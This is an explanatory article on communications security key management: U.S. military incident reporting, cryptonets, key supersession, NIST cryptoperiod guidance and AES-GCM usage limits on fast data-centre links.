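# COMSEC incident reporting, emergency key supersession and cryptoperiod limits

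## Keys, cryptonets and the people who control them

Communications security (COMSEC) covers the measures, equipment and keys that keep unauthorized people from reading or faking communications. Governments and armed forces rely on it because their classified traffic crosses channels outsiders can reach, such as radio, satellite links and leased fibre. The sender encrypts each message using a cipher and a key, which is a secret string of bits. The receiver decrypts it with the same key or a matching one, while anyone who intercepts it without the key sees what looks like random data.

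The people who run these systems assume that they will lose some keys. A courier may mislay a package, a clerk may photograph a key tape, or an aircraft may crash with keys loaded in its radio. United States rules therefore limit the cryptoperiod, the time a key may stay in use. They also require anyone who discovers a COMSEC incident (any occurrence that potentially jeopardizes the material or the transmissions) to report it within hours or days, and they let a designated official withdraw a key ahead of schedule. The incident is assessed afterwards to determine whether it was a compromise, meaning that, on the balance of the evidence, an unauthorized person obtained the secret.

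### What a thief gains

*Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), a U.S. Army doctrine manual, states that the effectiveness of encryption depends on controlling and accounting for keys. An enemy who taps a shared line can copy every bit on it. Cipher machines also get captured, sold and taken apart, so designers since the nineteenth century have assumed that the enemy knows how the machine works and that only the key is secret.

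Suppose three stations, A, B and C, share one radio channel and a single key, which they change every midnight. Someone who photographs Tuesday's key at station C can't read any messages if he has no receiver in range and no recordings of the channel. If he gets within range before midnight with equipment or software that runs the same cipher, he can read all three stations' messages live. He can also transmit messages that A and B will decrypt correctly and may well take for C's.

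Suppose an eavesdropper recorded the channel all Tuesday but has no key. If the cipher is sound, he can't read the contents, though he still learns when the stations transmitted and for how long. (Armies treat protection against this as a separate branch of COMSEC, called transmission security.) Storage is cheap, so he can keep the recordings for years, and if he later gets the right key, he can decrypt them as easily as traffic recorded that morning.

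An eavesdropper who has both the key that stations A, B and C shared on Tuesday and a recording of that day's traffic can read everything the three stations sent. It doesn't matter which he got first, or that the key leaked from C while the interesting messages passed between A and B. Wednesday's traffic remains safe as long as Wednesday's key wasn't derived from Tuesday's.

### Cryptonets and kinds of key

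Stations that hold a common key form a cryptonet, and the U.S. Army notes that a single cryptonet may include several communications networks. The extent of the damage from a lost key therefore depends on who holds the key, regardless of how the networks are connected.

Large cryptonets are convenient, but a key held by more stations is more likely to leak. If each station has a chance *p* of losing its copy in some period, and the losses are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* copies is lost is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an illustrative *p* of one in a thousand, this is about 0.3% for three stations and 26% for three hundred, and a loss in the larger net also exposes the traffic of a hundred times as many stations. Giving every pair of stations a separate key would limit the exposure, but it takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is three for three stations and 44,850 for three hundred,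 and no station could broadcast to all the others at once. Between these extremes, the U.S. Army's rule of thumb is that the controlling authority, the official who runs a cryptonet, keeps it as small as the mission allows.

The daily key in the example is a traffic key, which encrypts the data itself. Military documents call it a traffic encryption key, or TEK. Each station needs a new one every day, and sending it by courier is slow and sometimes dangerous. So the stations also hold a key-encryption key, used only to encrypt other keys. The net's control station encrypts Wednesday's traffic key under it and sends the result by radio, a procedure called over-the-air rekeying. An eavesdropper who records the transmission cannot use it without the key-encryption key.

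The U.S. Army typically keeps the key-encryption keys that protect key transfers in use for a quarter on extensive networks and for a year on small ones. Someone who recorded the whole channel for a quarter and then stole its key-encryption key could decrypt about ninety daily keys and read the messages sent under them. This is why the Army classifies a key-encryption key at the level of the keys it protects, and why the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) makes it an incident, except in emergencies, to send a traffic key over the air under a key-encryption key of lower classification. A unit can also destroy a batch of encrypted keys just by zeroizing (erasing) every copy of the key-encryption key that protects them.

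Both keys in the example are what American services call traditional keys, where both ends hold the same secret. The services also use asymmetric keys, which come in pairs, with a public half that anyone may see and a private half that stays with its owner. Asymmetric keys make forward secrecy possible, which means that someone who steals a long-lived key cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

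The usual way to get it is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Station A picks a random number *a* and station B picks *b*. They send each other *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*, computed modulo a large prime, where *g* is a public number. Each station raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number, and both arrive at *g*^(*ab*), from which they make the traffic key for that session. An eavesdropper who has both transmitted values cannot feasibly compute *g*^(*ab*). The stations' long-lived keys only sign the exchange, so that A can verify it is dealing with B. When the session ends, both sides erase *a*, *b* and the traffic key.

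A thief who steals B's signing key a month later can impersonate B from then on, but he cannot decrypt last month's recordings, because the secret numbers needed to do so have been erased. If B reuses the same *b* for a year, or a backup preserves it, the exchange still works but no longer provides forward secrecy. Forward secrecy also doesn't protect against someone who copies a traffic key from a machine's memory during the session, or against a future computer that can solve the underlying mathematical problem.

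The three-station net has no forward secrecy of this kind, since one stolen key-encryption key exposes everything it ever wrapped. The net has to rely on procedure instead, destroying old keys quickly everywhere they are held.

Commercial data centres that use encrypted interconnects face a similar problem. These links join processors, servers or sites that work together on one AI workload, such as training a large model across several buildings. The machines at either end hold keys much as the stations of a cryptonet do, so the same questions apply to an AI developer as to a military net: how long does each key last, who is told of a loss, and who can order a replacement?

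### From reserve to superseded

The U.S. Navy sorts all keying material into reserve, effective and superseded key. A unit holds reserve key for future use, may use effective key now, and must destroy superseded key, which it may no longer use. The Navy's incident rules treat future key, which already has an effective date, separately from the reserve stock on board.

One type of Navy canister holds 31 segments of key tape, each with a different key. If station C draws one for July and uses a segment a day, then on 10 July segment 10 is effective, segments 11 to 31 are future key, and August's unopened canister is reserve. Segments 1 to 9 are superseded. A key is ordinarily superseded on a date fixed in advance, which is called regular supersession. One-time pads and test keys are superseded when they are used, which is called irregular supersession. Emergency supersession is an unplanned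 change of key, usually after a compromise.

The damage from a theft depends heavily on whether the key is yet to be used, in use or already used. If someone copies August's canister on 10 July and station C notices, the controlling authority can issue a different canister and the thief gains nothing. Copying segment 10 exposes whatever the stations have already sent that day and whatever they send before they change keys. Copying segments 1 to 9 exposes nine days of recorded traffic, and there is no remedy because a new key protects only messages that have not been sent yet.

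That is why the U.S. Navy still requires a report when someone loses control of superseded key, though less urgently than for key in current use. The U.S. Army calls for keying material to be destroyed within 12 hours of supersession, and after a compromise it has the controlling authority order a review, where warranted, of the traffic that the lost key protected. Prompt destruction limits what a thief can get. If he takes C's July canister on the 10th and the station has destroyed its old segments, he gets 22 keys, all of them replaceable. If the station has destroyed none, he gets all 31. But every station has to destroy its old segments, because a thief could use a copy forgotten at B even if A and C had destroyed theirs.

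### Who does what

The National Security Agency (NSA) heads the American COMSEC system. Its director sets national policy and approves cryptographic equipment, and its facilities at Fort Meade and Finksburg, Maryland, generate every type of key in use. Lower-level military accounts can generate their own traditional keys when authorized.

Each cryptonet that runs on traditional key has a controlling authority, normally a commander or a subordinate to whom the commander has delegated the role in writing. According to the U.S. Army, this official sets the cryptoperiod and approves extensions, sets the dates when keys take effect and expire, and authorizes replacements. It makes sense for one official to make these decisions because a station that changes its key an hour before the others drops off the net, and staff at one station can't know what the loss of their copy means for the others.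 Asymmetric key has no controlling authority, and the U.S. Navy assigns the corresponding duties to a command authority.

The account manager, as custodian, receives, stores and inventories keys, issues them against signature and sees that they are destroyed. The manager can therefore tell which unit holds which copy, but does not decide when a key changes. Users load keys into the equipment, guard them and report anything that might endanger them. The U.S. Army places ultimate responsibility for safeguarding material on whoever has it in hand. For top secret keys, it also requires two authorized people to be present, each able to spot the other's mistakes or misconduct.

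Several authorities share responsibility for evaluating incidents. In the U.S. Navy, the controlling authority evaluates incidents that involve its own keys. A separate evaluating authority decides whether the case needs further reporting, can require a full final report on a compromise, and then closes the case. The reporting unit's place in the chain of command determines which body this is (Marine Corps headquarters for Marines, a fleet command for ships). NSA must act on every cryptographic and personnel incident and on some physical ones, and a service authority makes the final decision on whether an incident resulted in an insecurity.

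A controlling authority that finds a compromise must then rekey its own net, perhaps in the middle of an operation, so it may prefer not to find one. The Navy's overlapping arrangement addresses this by having others review the case too. When a Navy controlling authority is the violator in a physical incident, the report goes to the service's central COMSEC office for action. The U.S. Army relies more on the controlling authority, which evaluates incidents locally and must promptly inform NSA and the Army's incident monitoring office of any compromise.

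### Which rules are public

Much of this material is public, including the U.S. Army's doctrine manual, which is approved for unlimited release, and the Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021), the instruction that assigns COMSEC responsibilities across the department. The U.S. Navy manual, available on a Marine Corps website, is by far the most detailed of the three, but it is dated. It describes a key management system that NSA had already marked for retirement in 2017, and the services may since have changed particular deadlines or titles. The Army takes its definitions of controlling authority and key management from the glossary (CNSSI 4009) of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which issues the national instructions for classified systems. Editions of the glossary have been public for well over a decade.

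The current version of CNSSI 4003, the national instruction on COMSEC incidents, does not appear to be openly published, although the difficulty of finding a copy does not prove that the government withholds it. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995) and *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000) turned the applicable parts of earlier versions with the same number into service rules that are now freely available. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the services' versions of the national rule, and they cannot always tell which deadlines are national and which were set by a single service.

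## How long a key may stay in use

The armed services' rules establish who sets a key's cryptoperiod. The fullest public explanation of why keys need one is in Part 1 of the *Recommendation for Key Management*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes cryptographic guidance for the U.S. government's unclassified systems. The current version of Part 1 is the fifth revision, from May 2020. NIST's standards don't bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them.

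Barker and Barker (2025) have drafted a sixth revision under the same title, and NIST took comments on it until 5 February 2026. The draft doesn't seem to have become final since. In September 2026, the vendor Encryption Consulting still told readers to follow revision 5 in its online guide, *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*

### Why keys expire

NIST gives six reasons for a time limit, and three of them concern code-breaking. A short cryptoperiod leaves the analyst less material encrypted under any one key and less time for heavy computation. It also stops people from relying on an algorithm beyond its expected life. The first two reasons matter little with a sound modern cipher. Testing every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10^19 years, so it hardly matters whether the key lasts a day or a year. The analyst can also keep attacking old recordings after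 the key changes, so changing it only limits what he can read if he succeeds.

The other three reasons concern people who get hold of the key itself. A time limit caps how much one stolen key reveals, how much time intruders have to get past the locks, procedures and passwords around it, and how long an accidental disclosure does damage. According to NIST, these considerations often influence the cryptoperiod more than the algorithm does, since breaking into a system usually takes fewer resources than breaking an approved cipher. Barker and Barker write that the choice between a one-year and a two-year period comes mainly from the concern that someone is more likely to gain access to the key within two years than within one.

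Suppose an intruder has recorded all the traffic and has a 5% chance each year of obtaining whatever key is in use. With two successive one-year keys, each has a 5% chance of exposing one year of traffic, so the expected loss over the two years is 0.1 years of traffic. A single two-year key has a 9.75% chance of exposing both years, so the expected loss is 0.195 years of traffic. Doubling the cryptoperiod therefore nearly doubles the expected loss.

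### What lengthens or shortens the period

NIST lists fourteen factors for setting a cryptoperiod but gives no formula for combining them. Several concern how hard the key is to reach. A key inside hardware built to the top level of the federal standard for cryptographic modules can reasonably stay in use longer than one held in software on a personal computer, as can a key in a locked facility compared with one in an open office. A shorter period is appropriate when turnover among system administrators is high, more stations share the key, or more copies are in circulation.

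The limit also depends on how long the data must stay secret, which may be one night for a patrol order and decades for an informant's name. NIST recommends shorter periods as the sensitivity of the information or the importance of the process rises, because each compromise then does more harm. It also considers the volume of traffic, the adversary's skill and money, and the prospect of quantum computers. Some algorithms become unsafe after a certain number of uses with the same key, so the key may need to be changed before its scheduled date.

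Stored data can justify a longer cryptoperiod because its key is harder to replace. A station that changes the key on a radio channel simply starts using the new one, but a company that changes the key on a large database may have to decrypt and re-encrypt all of it. NIST calls such costs "painfully high" in some cases and accepts a longer cryptoperiod there, provided that the owner pays for better protection of the key.

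### Separate limits for encrypting and decrypting

NIST divides the cryptoperiod of a symmetric key, the kind both ends share, into two parts that may overlap. The holder may use the key to apply protection, for instance by encrypting, during the originator-usage period, and to remove or check that protection during the recipient-usage period. An office might encrypt files under one key throughout 2026, then keep the key until the end of 2029 only to read them. NIST counts the whole span as the cryptoperiod, although people have traditionally used the word for the originator-usage period only.

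On a live link the receiver decrypts almost immediately, so the two periods coincide. Military nets mostly work this way. When Tuesday's key expires at midnight, the stations have already read Tuesday's messages and can destroy the key promptly. The office in the example, however, has to keep and guard its 2026 key for three more years, and a thief who finds the key in 2029 can read everything the office encrypted with it in 2026.

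The private and public keys in an asymmetric pair can have different cryptoperiods, and which is longer depends on how the pair is used. In a signature pair, the owner signs with the private key for one to three years and then destroys it, but others can still use the public key to verify old signatures. In a key-transport pair, senders encrypt keys with the receiver's public key. They often stop using it first, while the receiver keeps the private key to decrypt keys that have already arrived. Renewing a certificate doesn't extend these limits, because NIST counts the time covered by all certificates for the same public key together.

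The table gives the periods NIST suggests for its 19 key types, with related types grouped. NIST describes these periods as rough, order-of-magnitude guidelines and expects users to adjust them.

| Key type | Period for applying protection | Period for removing or checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-encryption key, large volumes in a short time (such as a busy link) | About a day or a week | Up to 3 years more |
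| Data-encryption key, smaller volumes | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years more |
| Key-encryption key, very many keys in a short time | About a day or a week | Up to 3 years more |
| Key-encryption key, few keys | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years more |
| Symmetric authentication key | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years more |
| Master key, from which a system derives others | About 1 year | Not applicable |
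| Signature pair | Private half: 1 to 3 years | Public half: several years |
| Authentication pair | 1 to 2 years | Same period |
| Key-transport pair | Public half: 1 to 2 years | Private half: up to 2 years, longer for some stored e-mail |
| Long-lived key-agreement keys | 1 to 2 years | Usually the same period |
| Single-use key-agreement pair | One transaction | Same transaction |
| Authorization keys | Up to 2 years | Same period |
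| Random-number generation key | Depends on the generator's design | Not applicable |

NIST's summary table gives only the two-year maximum for data-encryption keys. The figure for busy links, "a day or a week", appears in the text. An AI developer who read only the table could use one key for two years on a fast link between two data centres and believe that this followed the guidance.

Barker and Barker's draft keeps both figures for data in transit and expands the list to 29 key types. For stored data, it would replace the two-year limit on encrypting with a user-set cap on the amount encrypted under each key, perhaps a single file or disk sector. Each key that protects other stored keys would similarly have a limit on how many it may wrap. Stored information would then stay readable for as long as its owner needs it, and any one stolen key would expose only a small part.

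The draft also adds keys for encapsulation, in which a sender generates a secret key and seals it so that only the holder of a particular private key can recover it. One of NIST's new quantum-resistant standards works this way. A long-lived encapsulation key would last one or two years. A single-use key would last for one exchange, after which its owner should destroy the private half as soon as possible so that no one can later use it on a recording of the exchange.

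### Military periods

American key tape carries a letter code for the cryptoperiod, so an operator who tears off a segment can see how long it may stay in use. In the U.S. Navy's list, A means daily, B weekly, C monthly, F three months, I six months and G yearly. The daily and weekly periods match NIST's figure for busy links, and the yearly period is within NIST's limit for keys that protect less material.

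The U.S. Army gives its COMSEC accounts keys that last a year and credentials that last a month. If the other end checks the credential, someone who steals an account's key can impersonate that account for at most a month before also needing a new credential. The Army still has to change the key only once a year.

The controlling authority can approve an extension, for example when a courier is late with the next key. A station that keeps using Tuesday's key on Wednesday without approval has committed a reportable COMSEC incident, even if nobody has stolen anything. A strict rule makes sense because the extra day adds to what a thief could read, and anyone assessing a later theft would have the wrong dates for when the key was in use.

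### Commercial products on classified networks

NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme is the closest classified equivalent to ordinary corporate encryption. It lets agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial products, so an adversary who defeats the outer layer must still defeat the inner one. The devices prove their identity to one another with certificates, each a signed statement from a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a given device.

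In version 2.0 of the programme's key-management rules, NSA capped certificates for end-user devices, such as laptops, at 12 months if a locally run authority had issued them. The current cap is 14 months, perhaps to give organizations that renew once a year some leeway. If a laptop is stolen at a random point in its certificate's life, a 12-month certificate has six months left on average and a 14-month certificate has seven.

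If an agency knows of the theft, its certificate authority can revoke the certificate before it expires by putting it on a signed list, and other equipment that checks the list will refuse the laptop. So that equipment could find the list, version 2.0 required systems that publish their lists at fixed web addresses to include at least one address in the certificates that both layers' authorities issued to user devices, each layer's encryption equipment and the management services. The expiry date still matters when nobody notices the theft or the equipment cannot fetch a current list.

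These caps don't determine how long the traffic keys last. Where the devices' sessions have forward secrecy, the 14-month limit mainly restricts impersonation. (Public websites' certificates follow separate, shorter limits.)

### One day against thirty

The benefit of a shorter cryptoperiod is easiest to calculate for a static key, which stations load and use unchanged until its period ends. Suppose stations A, B and C change their key every *T* days, and an adversary who has recorded all their traffic steals one key. He can then read *T* days of traffic, which is one day under a daily key and thirty under a monthly one. Changing the key daily instead of monthly therefore reduces the traffic he can read by about 97%.

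On average, he steals the monthly key halfway through its life, so even an immediate replacement saves only about fifteen of the thirty days.

The calculation assumes that one theft yields one key, which can be false depending on how the stations distribute their keys. Station C receives 31 daily segments in one canister. Someone who copies them all without being noticed can read a month of traffic, just as if he had stolen one monthly key. Stealing a quarterly key-encryption key is worse, because it decrypts about ninety daily keys. Changing the key daily protects the net only against a thief who gets a single day's key.

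The gain also shrinks when the thief can come back. Suppose he has access for *D* days and copies each new key as it takes effect. He can read everything from those days, plus what his first key protected before he arrived and what his last key protects after he leaves. If he arrives and leaves at random points in the cycle, each of those extra periods averages *T*/2 days, so he can read an average of *D* + *T* days in total.

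| Length of the thief's access | Days he reads, daily key | Days he reads, 30-day key | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 days | 31 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 91 | 120 | 1.3 |
| 365 days | 366 | 395 | 1.1 |

The thirtyfold advantage shrinks to 8% after a year of continuous access. John Walker, who sold U.S. Navy keys to the Soviet Union for years, had this kind of access, as does malware that reads each new key from a server's memory.

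Changing keys often can still help against such a thief if every copy he makes risks exposing him. With an illustrative 1% chance of being caught each time, a spy who copies twelve monthly keys has about an 11% chance of being caught within the year. If he has to copy 365 daily keys on separate occasions, the chance rises to 97%. If the daily keys arrive in monthly canisters and he copies a whole canister at a time, the chance is 11% again. With malware, repeated copying may not raise the chance of detection, because the hundredth read of a key from memory can look the same as the first.

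### The cost of frequent changes

NIST says that short cryptoperiods generally improve security, except when people distribute keys by hand. Changing those keys more often means handling them more, which may expose them. Where strong encryption hardware is in use, NIST suggests that a few well-controlled distributions may be wiser than many careless ones.

Suppose each key change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the new key. Over a year, the chance of at least one exposure is about 1% with monthly changes and 31% with daily ones. But an exposure compromises thirty days of traffic under monthly changes and one day under daily changes, so the expected loss is about a third of a day of traffic per year on either schedule, despite the extra handling that daily changes require.

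The daily schedule does create more work, because someone has to report and investigate every exposure, however little traffic it involves. Even a single exposed day may include the most important message. The calculation also assumes that people handle the three-hundredth key of the year as carefully as the third. If they get careless, the chance of exposure per change rises and the daily schedule becomes the worse choice, which is the situation NIST warns about.

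Changing keys more often causes more outages. In a net of three hundred stations, monthly changes require 3,600 key loads a year and daily changes require 109,500. If one load in a thousand fails, about four stations a year drop off the net under the monthly schedule and about 110 under the daily one, each until somebody loads the right key. NIST cautions that short cryptoperiods can be counterproductive where keeping the service running is the top priority and rekeying is prone to error. A commander may well prefer some added risk of interception to losing contact with a ship during an operation.

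Software that changes keys automatically removes most of the handling, and each change takes very little effort, so a commercial network can use cryptoperiods far shorter than any courier could support. But a fault in the rekeying software can break every link that depends on it at once, whereas a clerk's mistake usually cuts off one station. An operator considering hourly keys needs to know how often that software fails, and whether the links keep running on the old key when it does.

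## How much data one key may protect

Some limits depend on how much data a key encrypts, so even an hourly key can last too long on a fast link. An 800 Gb/s link, about as fast as the network ports in new AI clusters, sends 100 gigabytes a second, so its key can reach a data limit within seconds. A 16 kb/s radio channel needs about 19 months to send 100 gigabytes, so a daily key expires long before the volume of data matters.

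Fast links usually encrypt data with AES-GCM. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) applies AES to whole messages and adds a tag to each that lets the receiver detect changes. NIST standardized GCM in 2007 in SP 800-38D. MACsec, which encrypts Ethernet links, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic, use GCM.

### The number that must not repeat

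For each message, the sender pairs the key with a nonce, a number that it must never use twice under the same key. The nonce is not secret. AES encrypts the nonce together with a block count (1, 2, 3 and so on) to produce a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines this stream with the message by exclusive-or (XOR), which is bit-by-bit addition without carrying.

If a sender uses one nonce for two messages, P and P′, both get the same stream S, and an eavesdropper sees P ⊕ S and P′ ⊕ S. When he XORs the two, S cancels and he has P ⊕ P′. If he knows or can guess part of P, such as a standard header or a run of zeros, he can read the matching part of P′, but other messages stay secret.

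The damage to authentication is worse. GCM makes each tag by hashing the ciphertext under a secret value H, then masking the result with one more AES output that depends on the nonce. H stays the same for every message under the key. When a nonce repeats, the masks cancel just as the streams did, leaving a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can intercept a packet, change it and attach a valid tag. If he knows what the packet contained, he can choose what the receiver will read. On a link that carries model weights between buildings, he could alter the weights in transit until the key changes.

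NIST calls the rule against repeating a nonce almost as important as the secrecy of the key. It requires the chance of any nonce repeating under one key to be at most 2^−32, about one in 4.3 billion, and allows two ways of meeting that target. The sender can build the nonce from a device number, for which NIST suggests 32 bits, and a counter that rises with every message, for which it suggests 64. Alternatively, the sender can draw at least 96 bits at random. All the devices that share the key may then together encrypt at most 2^32 messages. That many nonces form about 2^63 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−96, so the chance of a repeat is about 2^−33.

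Large cryptonets therefore reach a key's limit sooner. If 1,024 devices share a key, choose nonces at random and split the allowance equally, each may send about 4.2 million messages. Counter-based nonces avoid this cap, but only if every device has its own device number. If a technician copies one machine's configuration to another, including the key and device number, the two machines may repeat nonces from the first packet.

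A power cut can do the same if a device restarts with the old key and its counter back at zero. NIST requires equipment validated under the federal standard for cryptographic modules to be designed to prevent this. The device can store a counter value somewhat ahead of the one in use and resume from there, or block encryption until it has a new key.

Where operators can't guarantee unique nonces, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of AES-GCM in which a repeated nonce does far less damage. However, it has to make two passes over each message and encrypts at about two-thirds the speed of AES-GCM, which is a serious drawback on links chosen for their speed.

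### When the packet counter runs out

A link that encrypts each packet separately needs a new nonce for each packet. A 32-bit counter provides 2^32 nonces, about 4.3 billion, and the link must change the key before the counter repeats.

How quickly the counter runs out depends on the packet size. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and this estimate assumes another 20 bytes' worth of time on the line for the signal that announces each frame and the gap after it. An 800 Gb/s link can then carry up to 1.19 billion of the smallest frames a second, which exhausts the counter in 3.6 seconds. If encryption adds 32 bytes to each frame for a header and a tag, the link carries fewer frames a second and the counter lasts about 5 seconds.

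| Frame size | Encryption overhead | 32-bit counter lasts | 64-bit counter lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Ignored | 3.6 seconds | About 490 years |
| 64 bytes | 32 bytes | 5.0 seconds | About 680 years |
| 9,000 bytes | Ignored | 6 min 27 s | About 53,000 years |
| 9,000 bytes | 32 bytes | 6 min 29 s | About 53,000 years |

These times are for one direction of a full link. AI training moves data mostly in large frames, and links are often partly idle, so real counters would usually last longer than the times in the first two rows. But an operator can't plan on that, since a fault or a hostile program on one server may fill the link with tiny packets. The counter runs out quickly mostly because the link is fast. On a 1 Gb/s link, the same 32-bit counter would last over an hour in the worst case and about three and a half days with large frames.

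Random nonces don't help, because NIST's cap on them is also 2^32 messages. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called this cap a significant problem, since busy applications may have to change keys often. NIST has been revising SP 800-38D since 2024. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of the mode, wGCM, with 32-byte blocks and 24-byte nonces. Each key could then protect 2^64 messages, and the chance of a random nonce repeating would be at most about 2^−64. Comments closed on 31 July 2026 and NIST had published no draft text by late August, so the 2007 limits still stand.

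### A limit on the total data

A 64-bit counter solves the nonce problem, but an attacker who knows enough of the plaintext could still, in principle, distinguish the keystream from random data. Under a single key, AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, so no 16-byte block of the keystream repeats, whereas random blocks occasionally would. The attacker could notice that the repeats are missing. Among *s* blocks there are about *s*²/2 pairs, and two random blocks match with probability 2^−128. The attacker's advantage is therefore about *s*²/2^129, which quadruples when the amount of data doubles.

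The fuller version of this bound comes from Günther (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft from the research group on cryptography that works alongside the internet's standards bodies:

CA ≤ (*s* + *q* + 1)² / 2^129

CA is the confidentiality advantage, roughly the probability that an attacker can tell the ciphertext from the output of a random function. Here *s* is the total length of all messages in 16-byte blocks, including any header that is authenticated but not encrypted, and *q* is the number of messages. The formula assumes that AES itself has no weakness. When messages are large, *q* is tiny next to *s*, so the formula reduces to the simple square.

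An attacker with this advantage hasn't found the key, and the leak is far less harmful than a repeated nonce. From any two blocks, he learns only that their keystreams differ, which rules out one of the 2^128 possible differences between the two plaintexts.

Operators have to decide how large an advantage they will accept, and their choice determines how long the key may last:

| Largest advantage accepted | Data under one key | Time at 100 GB/s |
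|---|---|---|
| 2^−60 | 389 GB | 3.9 seconds |
| 2^−50 | 12.4 TB | 2.1 minutes |
| 2^−40 | 398 TB | 66 minutes |
| 2^−32 | 6.4 PB | 17.7 hours |

TLS 1.3 follows the first row. It sends data in records of up to 16,384 bytes. The *Limits on Key Usage* section of its 2018 specification allows AES-GCM about 2^24.5 (some 24 million) full-size records on a connection before the two ends should change keys, which is the 389 GB in the table. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since replaced the 2018 text, as it announced in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). Drafts of the new edition required the key change that the 2018 text recommended.

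### Four seconds or eighteen hours

The first and last rows use the same formula for the same cipher and differ only in the accepted risk. The designers of TLS aimed for a confidentiality advantage below 2^−60, which is 2^28 times smaller than 2^−32. Because the advantage grows as the square of the data, the permitted data differs by the square root of that factor, 2^14 or 16,384. Multiplying 3.9 seconds by 16,384 gives 17.7 hours.

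The cipher does not fail at either figure. At full speed, the square bound would take more than 90 years to reach one half. Aiming as low as 2^−60 makes sense for a protocol that runs on billions of connections, because the risks add up. The 2^−32 figure is NIST's limit on repeated nonces. SP 800-38D doesn't apply it to the square bound, so an operator who does is making their own judgement. That judgement is defensible for a single key, given how little the attacker learns.

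But a busy link goes through many keys, and the attacker may succeed against any of them. Günther therefore rules out the single-key limits for links that rekey and gives a different bound. For protocols that mask their nonces with a secret random value, as TLS 1.3 does, it is

AEA ≤ (*q* + *v*) · *L* · *B* / 2^127

AEA is the attacker's combined advantage in breaking secrecy or forging a message. *q* is the number of messages under all keys together, *v* the number of forgery attempts, *L* the number of blocks in the longest message, and *B* the largest number of blocks encrypted under any one key. If nearly all messages are full-size and forgery attempts are few, (*q* + *v*) · *L* is about the total data sent, so the advantage grows in proportion to both the total data and the data per key.

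In a year at full speed, the link sends about 2 × 10^17 blocks. To keep the attacker's advantage over the whole year within 2^−32, each key may encrypt only about 3.2 TB, which takes 32 seconds. A single key held to the same target lasts eighteen hours. With TLS's four-second keys, the year's total is about 2^−35. TLS can't keep the total within 2^−60, because each key could then encrypt only about 12 KB, less than one full record. Günther notes that operators may reasonably accept a higher total across many keys, since the attacker can't choose which one he breaks.

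Very short limits also cause problems, because each key change can fail. A four-second limit means about eight million changes a year on each link, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about eight failures per link each year. A half-minute limit reduces that to about one. For a large cluster, a limit between half a minute and an hour looks more sensible than either extreme, provided the operator has decided what total risk to accept. The day or week that Barker and Barker keep in their draft for busy links is too long at this speed, because under the single-key formula a day of full use gives an advantage of about 2^−31 and a week about 2^−25.

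A 32-bit packet counter also limits how much data one key protects. With 9,000-byte frames, it runs out after about 39 TB, when an attacker's advantage under that key is still around 2^−47. A 64-bit counter is too large to limit the data in practice, so an operator who adopts one to avoid frequent key changes needs to set a separate data limit, and somebody has to check that the equipment enforces it. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, reportedly leaves enforcement to the calling application.

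The risk of forgery limits a key's use much less, as long as nonces never repeat and tags are the full 16 bytes. By Günther's single-key bound, an attacker who replaced every 9,000-byte frame on the link with a fake for a year would have less than a 2^−69 chance of getting even one accepted. Shorter tags are easier to forge, and NIST (2024) plans to drop those under 96 bits from the revised standard.

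### Why a new key may not stop a thief

Automatic rekeying addresses both limits. Each new key lets the nonces restart and limits the data encrypted under any one key. It may not help after a theft, though, because many systems compute the next key from a secret they already hold, as TLS 1.3's built-in key update does.

Suppose a thief copies that secret from a server's memory at noon and keeps recording the link. The two ends change their key every 3.9 seconds, or more than 11,000 times by midnight, but the thief can compute each new key the same way they do. If the link runs at full speed, he can read 4.3 petabytes of traffic by midnight, as much as if the key had never changed. The morning's traffic is safe if the machines erased their earlier secrets, because the computation can't feasibly be run backwards.

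To shut the thief out, the two ends need a secret that he can't compute from what he stole. Günther points to a fresh key exchange, such as Diffie–Hellman, which can restore security after a compromise. If the link in the example ran one every hour, a thief who only listens could read up to 360 terabytes before losing access at one o'clock. The exchange wouldn't stop a thief who could still read the server's memory or who used a stolen signing key to impersonate the server.

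## Recognizing and reporting a COMSEC incident

Rekeying software changes keys on schedule whether or not someone has stolen one. An operator usually has to learn of a theft to shut the thief out for good, so someone has to notice a problem and tell the controlling authority. The armed services therefore specify what their people must report, how fast and to whom. The U.S. Navy's rules are in *EKMS-1E*, the key-management manual from the Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS), the office that administers the Navy's COMSEC programme.

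### What counts as an incident

The Navy classifies COMSEC incidents as cryptographic, personnel or physical. A cryptographic incident is a fault in the encryption or in how people use it. For example, a cipher machine breaks down and transmits plain text, an operator skips the required test of a machine's alarm, or a virus turns up on a computer that manages keys.

Personnel incidents include defection, espionage and the capture of someone who has had access to keys. Giving an unauthorized person a PIN or password for secure equipment also belongs here, as does deliberately falsifying COMSEC records. (The Air Force used to treat falsified records as a physical incident, so the boundaries are partly a matter of convention.)

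The physical category is the broadest and covers a lost segment of key tape, a package that arrives with a torn inner wrapper, an unauthorized photograph of a key, and a lone person handling top secret key that two people should control. A unit must also report finding key tape that it had recorded as destroyed.

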